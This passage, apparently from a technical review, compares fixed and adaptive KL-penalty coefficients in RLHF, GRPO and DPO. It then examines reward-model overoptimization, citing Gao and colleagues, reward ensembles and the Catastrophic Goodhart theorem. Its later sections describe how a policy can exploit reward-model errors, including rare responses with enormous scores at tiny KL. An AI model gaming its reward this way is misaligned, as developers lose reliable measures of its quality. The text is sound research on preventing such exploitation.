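An empty response has zero KL only if the code leaves the decision to stop out of the calculation. Under the full definition, a policy that always stops immediately has a KL equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference does the same. If that probability is one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats, which is more than the 10 nats for the full response. With a very strong penalty, the exact optimum would be close to the averaged model, which writes responses of normal length. The collapse in length therefore probably comes from how the code counts KL, or from training getting stuck before it reaches the optimum. Chegini and colleagues leave the question to future work.

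Shorter responses can therefore be a sign that β is either too large or too small. In SALSA they accompanied a penalty that was too strong, but in the PPO runs of Lin and colleagues they were a sign of the kind of collapse that happened when β was too small.

### Sensitivity with right-or-wrong rewards

These sweeps date from when the reward usually came from a learned model and PPO was the standard algorithm. When a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, the effect of β on the optimum depends heavily on how difficult the prompt is. In Dymetman's formula, the optimal policy's log-odds of success exceed the reference policy's by 1/β, which gives the following success rates.

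| Reference policy's success rate | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.98% | above 99.99% |
| 1% | 36% | 99.6% | above 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 69% | above 99.99% |

For the easiest of these prompts, changing β from 0.25 to 0.05 makes little difference. For the hardest, it raises the success rate from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent. Below 0.05, the optimal success rate is almost the same for all three. If success rates on prompts like these differ between β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 in a sweep, the cause is almost certainly the training process, because the optimal rates are practically equal.

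In GRPO, when every response to a prompt is correct, or every response is wrong, all the rewards in the group are equal and the reward term is zero. If the loss includes a KL penalty, only that penalty remains, pulling the policy back toward the reference. With a success rate of 0.01 percent and 16 responses per group, about 99.8 percent of groups contain no correct answer. Even a small penalty could therefore slow learning by undoing some of what the policy has learned from other prompts. The same pull might also limit drift on prompts that give no useful reward signal, so a small penalty could make a collapse less severe while lowering the reward.

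In groups with both correct and incorrect responses, GRPO's effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation of the rewards. It falls from half of β at a success rate of 50 percent to about a tenth of β at 99 percent, so the penalty weakens during training as the policy becomes more reliable.

### Forgetting and variety

The best coefficient also depends on what the developer measures. Lin and colleagues tested coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger values partly reduced the model's loss of abilities it had before RLHF, such as translation and reading comprehension. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a much better balance between reward and retained abilities than a larger coefficient did. A developer who raises β only to prevent forgetting may be giving up reward unnecessarily.

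Mukobi and colleagues trained models with SuperHF at KL coefficients from 0 to 0.5, using five seeds and starting from either the original LLaMA-7B or a version already trained to follow instructions. They measured variety by how similar a model's responses to different prompts were. The instruction-tuned model had a wider range of coefficients that gave both high rewards and varied responses, so sensitivity to the coefficient depends partly on the starting model.

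## Have adaptive coefficients beaten fixed ones in direct comparisons?

Adaptive coefficients have not clearly beaten fixed ones. The cleanest comparison of a target-KL controller with a fixed β used simulated robots, and the two performed nearly equally well. Tests on language models tend either to compare the controller against using no penalty or to change something else at the same time.

There is some theoretical reason to expect only small differences. At the exact optimum, a fixed β and a controller that settle at the same KL produce the same policy. A controller can therefore do better only by reaching the desired KL with less tuning, or by working better when training falls short of the optimum, as it does in practice.

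### The simulated-robot test

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping, adaptive β and fixed β on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds per task and a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Method | Settings | Average scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
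| Adaptive β | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 nats | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed β | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by 0.02. The paper gives no error bars, but if scores on one task typically varied by 0.1 between seeds, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 21 runs would be about 0.03, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Clipping's lead of 0.08 over the best adaptive setting is more convincing.

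The controller wasn't obviously easier to tune, either. Changing the target by a factor of ten moved the score by up to 0.06, while changing β from 1 to 10 moved it by up to 0.03. On average, β = 3 did about as well as the best target, which seems to conflict with the paper's argument that no single β works well across problems, although β = 3 could still have done badly on one task.

Little of this carries over to RLHF. The penalty in these runs applies to the KL of each update and replaces clipping. Nothing holds the policy near its starting point, which is untrained and so not worth staying close to. The reward is exact, so the policy has no reward model to exploit. Hitting a KL target doesn't by itself raise the final reward, though, and that finding does carry over.

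*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) tests a new algorithm, RGPO, in this setting. RGPO also adapts β to the per-update KL. In four simulated-robot environments, it earned more reward than TRPO with about a seventh of the computation, although TRPO controlled the KL more tightly. TRPO uses a hard KL limit instead of a fixed coefficient, and the two algorithms differ in more than how they control KL.

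### A controller whose reward fell midway

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced APA, an algorithm that fits the policy's log-probabilities to those of a reward-tilted target. In an appendix, the researchers also trained a 125-million-parameter model with PPO, using one seed, both with Ziegler's controller at an initial β of 0.05 and with no KL control. Without control, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much higher KL. With the controller, the reward began to drop partway through training. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy having moved so far from the reference that the KL term dominated the reward.

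The penalty is β times the KL, so a large divergence can raise it both directly and by causing the controller to keep raising β while the KL is above the target. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value Zhu and colleagues list for another experiment. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 when the KL is 6 nats and 1.5 when it is 30. If β has doubled by the time the KL reaches 30 nats, the penalty is 3. A policy whose extra reward once justified its penalty now scores better by moving back toward the reference, even though it loses reward. The paper does not plot β, so it is unclear how much of the penalty's growth came from β and how much from the KL.

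The toy model used earlier to show overshoot gives a rough idea of whether a better gain or target would have prevented the drop. In that model, holding the KL at 6 nats requires β = 0.289, so an initial value of 0.05 is too low by a factor of nearly six.

| Initial β | Gain | Highest KL reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0064 | about 150 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | about 58 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | about 42 nats |
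| 0.289 | 0.1 | about 9 nats |

Batches of 64 responses, the size Zhu and colleagues generated, give the lowest gain when the horizon is 10,000. The highest gain is the usual setting in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which applied the same rule to several text-generation tasks. A higher gain helps, but a better initial β helps far more. A higher target would also have protected the reward by allowing more divergence.

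Reward can fall even when the controller is working correctly. On the optimal curve for normally distributed rewards, going from 58 nats back to 6 loses about two-thirds of the gain in reward, and a developer who sets a target of 6 nats has chosen that lower reward. The drop points to a fault in the controller only if the policy gets less reward than another policy at the same KL.

Zhu and colleagues blame the controller for PPO's occasional collapses, but they also report some instability without it. They didn't run PPO with a fixed β, so the experiment can't show that a fixed β would have done better. Their main comparison is slightly more relevant, because APA has a fixed coefficient and their PPO has a controller. They adjusted the settings until the two had similar KL on questions from StackExchange. APA earned more reward, and GPT-4 preferred its answers. However, the two algorithms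 have different losses, so the coefficient may not have contributed to APA's better results.

### Recent tests with GRPO

The best isolated result for a changing β comes from *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to find the on-screen element that an instruction refers to. The method multiplies β by the response's reward divided by the highest possible reward, so a response with zero reward has no KL penalty. *GuirlVG* reports a gain of 1.8 percent over the best fixed β in a sweep. But the multiplier is never above 1, so the average penalty is weaker than with the same β held constant. A fixed β equal to the average scaled β might have produced part of the gain. The method also has no target KL, so this result is not evidence for a KL controller.

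In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead tie β to the batch's accuracy. They argue that the penalty should be weak when a model fails most problems, because the reference policy is then a poor guide, and strong enough to preserve what the model has learned when it mostly succeeds. GRPO tends to do the opposite, since its penalty weakens relative to the reward as accuracy rises above 50 percent. Part of the new rule's effect may be to cancel this tendency.

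An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 76.7 percent of AIME 2025 competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 63.3 percent for ordinary GRPO (23 of the 30 problems, up from 19). The average gain over six benchmarks was 2.66 points. The method also changes which problems the model trains on, favoring those it solves about half the time, and these gains come from both changes together.

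Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter protocol in *FSPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO to repair structured data, using three training seeds and giving every method the same number of tokens, training steps and GPU-hours. Their baselines included the best static setting and Ziegler's controller. FSPO, their own controller, reached 66.1 percent accuracy on held-out tasks, at least 1.6 points above every baseline.

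FSPO, however, changes β together with other settings by choosing among three combinations. The most cautious uses β = 0.30, a sampling temperature of 0.7, and two responses per prompt, while the most exploratory uses β = 0.05, a temperature of 1.2, and seven responses. The result favors adjusting settings during training, but adjusting β might have contributed little to it.

The case for PID control is even weaker. The test that removed KL control can't isolate the effect of the PID terms, so the closest evidence from Zhou is a comparison of three adaptation methods over the same number of steps. The PID-controlled method gained 3.5 points of accuracy with a 95th-percentile KL of 0.19 nats per token, while one that adapted toward simple majority answers gained 1.8 points with a KL of 0.29. But the two methods also differ in how training targets are chosen, so the gap can't be attributed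 to PID.

### Adaptive β in DPO

Results from DPO are only indirect evidence, because β does a different job there. For each pair of responses, the DPO loss is −ln σ(β · M), where σ is the logistic function and M is the margin, meaning how much further the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. The size of the gradient is proportional to

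β · σ(−β · M)

When training begins, the margin M is zero and the gradient is proportional to β/2, so doubling β doubles the initial push away from the reference. For a given margin, raising β strengthens the push until β · M reaches about 1.28, then weakens it. At β = 0.1, this happens at a margin of 12.8 nats. A larger β still keeps the fully trained policy closer to the reference, but in a short run it can move the policy farther away.

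*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β with two feedback loops. A fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. A slow loop raises β when a moving average of the KL is above a target and lowers it when the average is below. Chai attributes the policy's drift to a high β. If so, the slow loop would speed up the drift it is meant to stop. This is likely while margins are small, although optimizers that rescale gradients would reduce the effect.

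The experiment used about 300 preference pairs, 120 training steps and one seed. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged responses to 200 new prompts. The two-loop method won 86.3 percent of comparisons against a fixed β and 86.0 percent against an annealed β, which follows a preset schedule. Judging by these figures, the annealed β performed about as well as the fixed one.

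The baseline may have been too weak for the 86 percent win rate to be decisive. Chai tested fixed β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and chose 0.2, the largest, so a larger value might have been better. The fast loop multiplies β by one plus four times the batch's entropy. If that entropy is scaled from 0 to 1, the method could raise β from its initial value of 0.1 to 0.5. With so few steps, faster learning alone could explain much of the gain.

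The win rates are also hard to reconcile. In a preliminary test on 50 prompts, the model trained with a fixed β of 0.2 beat the original model in 88 percent of comparisons, averaged over the two judges. If the two-loop method beats the fixed-β model 86 percent of the time, then under the preference model behind DPO it should beat the original model about 98 percent of the time, but the reported figure is 87 percent. Either the small preliminary test was misleading or the judges' preferences don't follow that preference model.

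Chai also ran two published methods that change β during training: β-DPO (2024), which uses the margins in each batch, and ε-DPO (2025), which estimates how a small change in β would affect the policy. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two-loop method won about 91 percent of comparisons against each of them, but with Gemini as the judge it won 64 percent. Because the results depend so much on the judge, the size of the advantage is unclear. On a set of safety prompts, the two-loop method beat the fixed β but lost about 70 percent of comparisons with the original, untrained model.

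### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison gives both methods equal tuning effort. If the best fixed β is at the edge of the range tested, the sweep should extend past that edge. Both versions also have to apply the penalty in the same place, either in the reward or in the loss.

A direct comparison also needs enough seeds. A test needs about 17 runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between seeds. Three seeds can detect only very large differences, unless the two methods tend to score high or low on the same seeds.

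Comparisons should use final policies with similar KL or whole curves of reward against KL. Otherwise a method can win on reward just by letting the policy move further from the reference model. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), raising a fixed β from 0.02 to 0.2 slightly improved the reward at a given KL, but lowered the reward at the end of training by more. Comparing only final rewards would hide that improvement. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* avoids this problem by varying the coefficient for two algorithms and plotting final reward against final KL. The resulting curves are about the same.

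Finally, the test needs a gold measure, something better than the reward that training optimizes. Human ratings are the obvious choice, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used them to compare fixed values of β. None of the studies below used them to compare a controller with a fixed β.

| Study | Tuning of the fixed β | Seeds | Similar final KL | Measure of quality |
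|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | Four values, against three targets | 3 per task | No | The true reward |
| Zhu and colleagues, PPO runs | No fixed β | 1 | No | The training reward |
| Chai | Three values, best at the edge | 1 | Not shown | Two language-model judges |
| Hu and colleagues | Best static bundle | 3 | Equal training budget instead | Accuracy on new tasks |

None of the four tests meets every requirement. Schulman and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of β, but they penalize a different KL. Hu and colleagues have the best-controlled test on a language model. A simple addition to any of these tests would be to train again with β fixed at its average from the adaptive run. If the second run does equally well, the benefit came from finding a good β rather than from changing it during training.

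### Why developers still choose one or the other

People who favor controllers mostly argue that controllers tolerate changes in reward scale and make runs easier to compare, not that they produce a higher final reward. For example, to compare ways of rewarding coherent reasoning, Zhou adjusted each version until its KL was about 0.15 nats per token, so the differences in accuracy could not be due to some versions drifting further than others.

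The argument for a fixed β is that it keeps the objective the same. In PPO, the value network learns to predict future reward minus future penalties, so whenever the controller changes β, the correct predictions change too. A fixed β also requires choosing only one number, whereas Ziegler's controller needs an initial β, a target, a gain and a clipping range. Zhu and colleagues criticize PPO for these extra settings and present APA's one main coefficient as an advantage.

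*ARES* raises a related problem for GRPO. If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, noise in the KL estimate adds variance to the training signal. This added variance grows with the square of β, so a controller that doubles β quadruples it. The paper proposes making the penalty a separate term in the loss and letting a controller adjust it there. In PPO, the same change would also keep β out of the value network's predictions, which would remove much of the objection to adjusting β.

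## Does the choice of method reduce overoptimization of the reward model?

A fixed coefficient, a controller and a limit all restrict how far the policy moves from the reference, but none of them corrects the reward model's errors. In the main experiment on this question, the size of the KL penalty had no measurable effect on true quality at a given KL. If that holds generally, the choice of method affects only the KL at which training stops and how reliably it stops there. Later results complicate this conclusion, mostly in experiments that changed the reward or the training algorithm.

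### How true quality changes with KL

The main experiment comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied overoptimization, the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while true quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they replaced the labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

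With PPO and no KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. One formula fitted the gold reward well:

R = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The paper writes b as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The formula probably fails very close to zero KL, where its slope approaches infinity.

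With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward is 1.17 at a KL divergence of 2 nats, peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and falls to 1.12 at 20 nats. It reaches zero near 55 nats, where the policy is no better than it was when training began.

The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, which gives the best KL. Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape for every a and b. If the policy's KL is s² times the best KL, its gold reward is s · (1 − ln s) times the maximum.

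| KL reached, relative to the best KL | Share of the maximum gold reward |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The peak is therefore quite flat. Training to half or twice the best KL loses less than 10 percent of the gain, but training to four times the best KL loses much more than stopping at a quarter of it.

The formula also seems to apply without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to methods in the same family as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

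### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one set of runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but their gold reward was not measurably better. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL.

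This is close to the earlier idealized result, in which stopping early and applying a penalty produce the same policy. But identical policies would have identical proxy rewards, and here the proxy rewards differed. The penalty made training more efficient at raising the proxy reward, as expected, but the additional proxy reward didn't correspond to better responses. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was larger with a penalty, so the researchers left it out of all their other experiments.

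If every method follows the same curve, a developer can compare them by their final KL. Suppose the best KL is 7.4 nats, as in the example, and a fixed β ends at 3.7 nats with half of the random seeds and at 14.8 with the other half. The average gold reward is then 94 percent of the maximum, and a controller that held every run at 7.4 nats would gain the remaining 6 percent. A controller helps more if the reward scale changes unnoticed. As shown earlier, doubling normally distributed scores quadruples the KL of the optimal policy for a fixed β. The policy would then end near 30 nats, and the gold reward would fall from 1.36 to 0.83. A controller would prevent this drop.

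Both calculations assume that the developer already knows the best KL, and finding it requires a gold measure. When Gao and colleagues used a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A target found with a small policy might therefore work for a larger one trained on the same reward model, although a comparison of two sizes is limited evidence.

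A penalty also has a practical advantage over early stopping. In the penalized runs with larger coefficients, the KL leveled off, so running them longer does little harm. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so someone has to stop the run at the right time.

Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also observed less overoptimization from PPO's own limit on each update than from an explicit KL penalty, although that limit restrains the KL from the reference only indirectly. They say they don't know why. The gold reward came from another reward model, whose errors may resemble those of the proxies, so human ratings could behave differently. The experiment varied only a fixed coefficient, so the conclusion about controllers and hard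 limits is an extrapolation.

### Different algorithms follow different curves

The single curve doesn't apply to other optimization methods. With best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed d · (a − b · d) instead. They chose this formula from data up to a KL of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results at about 10 nats, with 60,000 responses per prompt. The gold reward peaked at a much lower KL with best-of-n than with PPO, but PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward for the same proxy reward.

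The difference arises because changes of wording can add many nats of KL without affecting either model's score, while a small change that matters a great deal can add very few. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, although it works well within a single algorithm.

Results in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* suggest that the proxy reward and the KL together don't determine the quality of responses. The paper's algorithm, which learns the value of each token and derives the policy from those values, had about the same curve of reward against KL as PPO. Yet a language model judge consistently preferred the new algorithm's responses on both summarization and single-turn dialogue. The judge has its own biases, so this doesn't prove that the responses were better.

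In the study of DPO-like methods, adding a correction for response length to the objective also changed the relation between KL and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Better reward models move the peak

The constants a and b describe the reward model, so improving it changes what every method can achieve. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stayed nearly constant as the proxy reward model grew, while b fell steadily. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79, a gain of about 32 percent, compared with 6 percent from holding every run exactly at the old optimum.

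Collecting new comparisons during training could help even more. Gao and colleagues consider a policy that covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gains a term b · d · ln k, which multiplies both the distance to the peak and the peak's height by k. Two stages would move the example's peak to about 30 nats and raise it to 2.72. These figures are predicted, not measured, and the researchers expect the prediction to fail once the stages become too short.

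Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried an improvement that takes fewer resources. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods limit how much one model that overrates a response can raise its combined score.

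Their setup followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter proxy models in the main runs and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they also flipped 25 percent of the training labels, because human labelers often disagree. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing the gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which significantly reduced performance.

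The best coefficient therefore depends on the reward model, and here it differed by a factor of 20. The ensemble seems to remove errors on which the five models disagree, while the penalty seems to limit the damage from errors they share. Shared errors are likely because all five were trained on the same data and from the same pretrained model.

The KL values in that paper may overstate the true KL, because the estimator averages half the square of the log-ratio, which is accurate only for small divergences. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed with a mean of 8 nats and a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier example, the true KL is 8 but the estimator returns 40. With normally distributed log-ratios, a reading of 150 would correspond to a true KL of about 16. A target copied from those plots into code that averages the log-ratio itself could therefore be far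 too loose.

### When no coefficient is small or large enough

A stronger penalty normally limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more likely than under any exponential distribution.

Their proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the reference but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. If the probability that a response from the reference scores above t is 1/t³, a score above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that gives such responses in 1 percent of cases raises the average score by about 15, at a KL of only 0.15 nats. A policy that gives responses scoring above 100,000 in 0.01 percent of cases raises the average equally, at a KL of 0.0024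 nats. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL of at least 112 nats.

If the enormous scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because at least 99 percent of the responses are the same as before. No value of β prevents this, because the gain in score stays the same while the KL, and therefore the penalty, shrinks toward zero. The formula for the reward-tilted policy also doesn't define a valid policy, since its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β.

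The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve true quality. They are more pessimistic about a cap on the KL or a controller with a KL target. A cap limits how much true quality can improve, provided that quality is not heavy-tailed. Once the policy reaches the cap, it can raise the proxy further only by producing more extreme errors, and to stay within the cap it must produce errors less often or give up quality in its other responses. Giving up quality is a smaller sacrifice when the proxy reward is already large. The argument is informal, but it is one of the few reasons to expect a fixed coefficient and a limit on the KL to lead to different true quality.

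Whether this matters in practice depends on whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the written responses looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

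Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored as highly as possible. The best sequence was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. This is reassuring, but a better search might find a worse sequence. The problem can't occur if the reward has a maximum, as a right-or-wrong reward does, because no response can have an enormous score.

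Light tails are not enough to prevent overoptimization, though. Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nonetheless saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so that the features a policy exploits to inflate its score also make its responses worse.

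The paper gives a simple example of such dependence. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. Almost every response with a very high proxy score then has quality in this middle range, because large errors are more common than exceptional quality. The paper says the average quality of these responses approaches 0 as the proxy score rises, but it should approach 1, because responses near the top of the range need a smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, average quality stops improving however high the proxy score rises, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

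### Does the penalty address the wrong problem?

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers should change the objective rather than rely mainly on controlling divergence. A policy kept near the reference still maximizes a flawed reward, and the restriction rules out some real improvements.

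Their method assumes that the true rewards for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by up to a set total. It then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the true rewards. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the total error may be up to 1. The method gives the first response 60 percent of the probability, the second 40 percent and the third nothing. The second response gets a large share because a moderate error could make it the best. A KL penalty would instead spread the probability according to the reference policy, so it might leave the second response very rare if it was rare before training.

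The best reply to this objection comes from an inequality in the same paper. It bounds the average size of the reward model's error by the policy's KL and a constant that depends only on the reference. Wang and colleagues use it to justify allowing for larger errors as the KL grows. Rearranging it gives a guarantee for the ordinary penalty:

E[true reward] ≥ E[learned reward] − β · KL − β · ln E_ref[exp(|error|/β)]

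The first two terms on the right are the usual RLHF objective, and the last term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized objective also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. In this sense the penalty allows for errors in the learned reward, although it can't be used to identify them.

In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at 8 nats gains 4 in learned reward. Suppose the reward model's error is also normal under the reference, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A version of the inequality for signed errors then limits the average error at 8 nats to 2, so the true reward rises by at least 2, half of the learned gain.

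The guarantee has the same weakness as the KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, the last term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, which agrees with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. With normal errors, the guaranteed gain in the example keeps growing with KL, so the bound can't be used to predict where the true reward will peak. A developer also can't check the size of errors on responses that the reference model almost never produces.

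### Recent measurements

Wang and colleagues also measured how gold reward changed with KL for nine methods, averaging the results over five seeds. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the proxy agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7 percent of comparisons. The table shows seven of the methods, each at its highest gold reward, with rewards measured as gains over the initial policy.

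| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 nats |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 nats |
| Penalty on implausible tokens (Dai and colleagues) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 nats |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 nats |
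| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 nats |

The algorithms clearly follow different curves of gold reward against KL. At 32 to 33 nats, the gold reward was 1.43 for one method and 0.79 for another, so how a method treats errors in the reward can matter more than the KL at which it stops. The best KL also differed between algorithms, but perhaps not by enough to matter. If GRPO's curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found, stopping it at PPO's best KL of 27 nats would reduce its gain by less than 2 percent.

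These results don't settle the argument about the KL penalty, because none of the training losses included one. A run with a penalty might have matched PPO's 1.20, as the early-stopping result predicts, or done better. The regret method also had a small advantage, since its initial allowance for errors came from comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small set of prompts. Its best version still uses divergence from the reference, raising that allowance as the policy's KL grows.

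The ensembles' poor results seem to contradict those of Coste and colleagues, but the two groups made different comparisons. Coste and colleagues compared gold rewards mainly at the end of training, after a fixed number of updates, when the policy trained with a single reward model had already passed its peak. Wang and colleagues compared the peaks themselves. An ensemble could therefore reduce the harm from training too long without improving the best result achievable by stopping at the right time. Label noise and different reward models could also explain part of the disagreement.

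## What have published training pipelines disclosed?

Published KL coefficients have become smaller over time. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI adjusted the coefficient with a controller for two tasks and fixed it at 0.1 and 0.03 for two others. By 2022, published values included 0.02 and 0.001. By 2026, several recipes with verifiable rewards (those computed by a checker, such as a test suite) had no KL penalty. It is hard to tell how much weaker the penalty became, because few papers report the coefficient together with the reward scale and the KL reached in training.

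The table lists settings for training with a learned reward model. Three of its sources appear here for the first time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an OpenAI project on summarizing whole books. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses PPO to test whether further training reverses an earlier change to a model's behavior.

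| Year | Source and task | Coefficient or target | Reward scale | KL stated with the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive style | adaptive, target 6 nats | mean 0, variance 1 | the target |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | adaptive, target 10 nats | mean 0, variance 1 | the target |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | fixed, 0.1 | mean 0, variance 1 | none |
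| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | fixed, 0.03 | mean 0, variance 1 | none |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | fixed, 0.05 | human-written summaries average 0 | 14 and 18 nats |
| 2021 | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | fixed, 0.02 in most runs | human demonstrations average 0 | none |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | fixed, 0.02 | human demonstrations average 0 | none |
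| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | fixed, 0.001 | raw score | usually under 100 nats |
| 2026 | *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | fixed, 0.001 | not stated with the setting | none |

### Controllers and fixed coefficients began together

Lambert traces the KL penalty to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017. In his account, β was first set by a feedback controller, and practice later returned to small static values. But the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues already used both methods, with controllers for the style tasks and fixed coefficients for summarization. Stiennon and colleagues then continued the work on Reddit summaries with a fixed β, and later projects copied their setup. Controllers may therefore have become less common partly because the most influential follow-up built on the summarization work,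 which never used them.

A fixed KL coefficient works best when the reward scale is stable. In their main summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was training. They normalized its scores to keep the scale consistent, so β = 0.03 gave the KL penalty the same weight relative to the reward throughout a run.

On that scale, both fixed coefficients are weak. If rewards were normally distributed, the optimal policy would have a KL divergence from the reference of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and about 556 nats at β = 0.03. Runs of 2 million responses probably ended far below 556 nats.

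"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives a KL target of 10 nats for the positive style task, but Hugging Face found a target of 6 nats for both style tasks in the released code. The two targets may belong to different runs, because the code works only with a 124-million-parameter model and the main results came from one with 774 million parameters.

Hugging Face reproduced the style tasks but not the summarization tasks. One summarization run took almost four days and would cost about $3,000 at the cloud price they quote. The reward rose, but unlike the original model, theirs did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences from the source. Their results therefore support the controller settings but not the fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 used for summarization.

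### How one project arrived at 0.05

Stiennon and colleagues published the most useful record of this period, listing both the coefficient and the KL divergence from the supervised model for each policy they trained with PPO. The last column below shows the average penalty, which is the product of the two.

| Reward model | Policy size | β | KL reached | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
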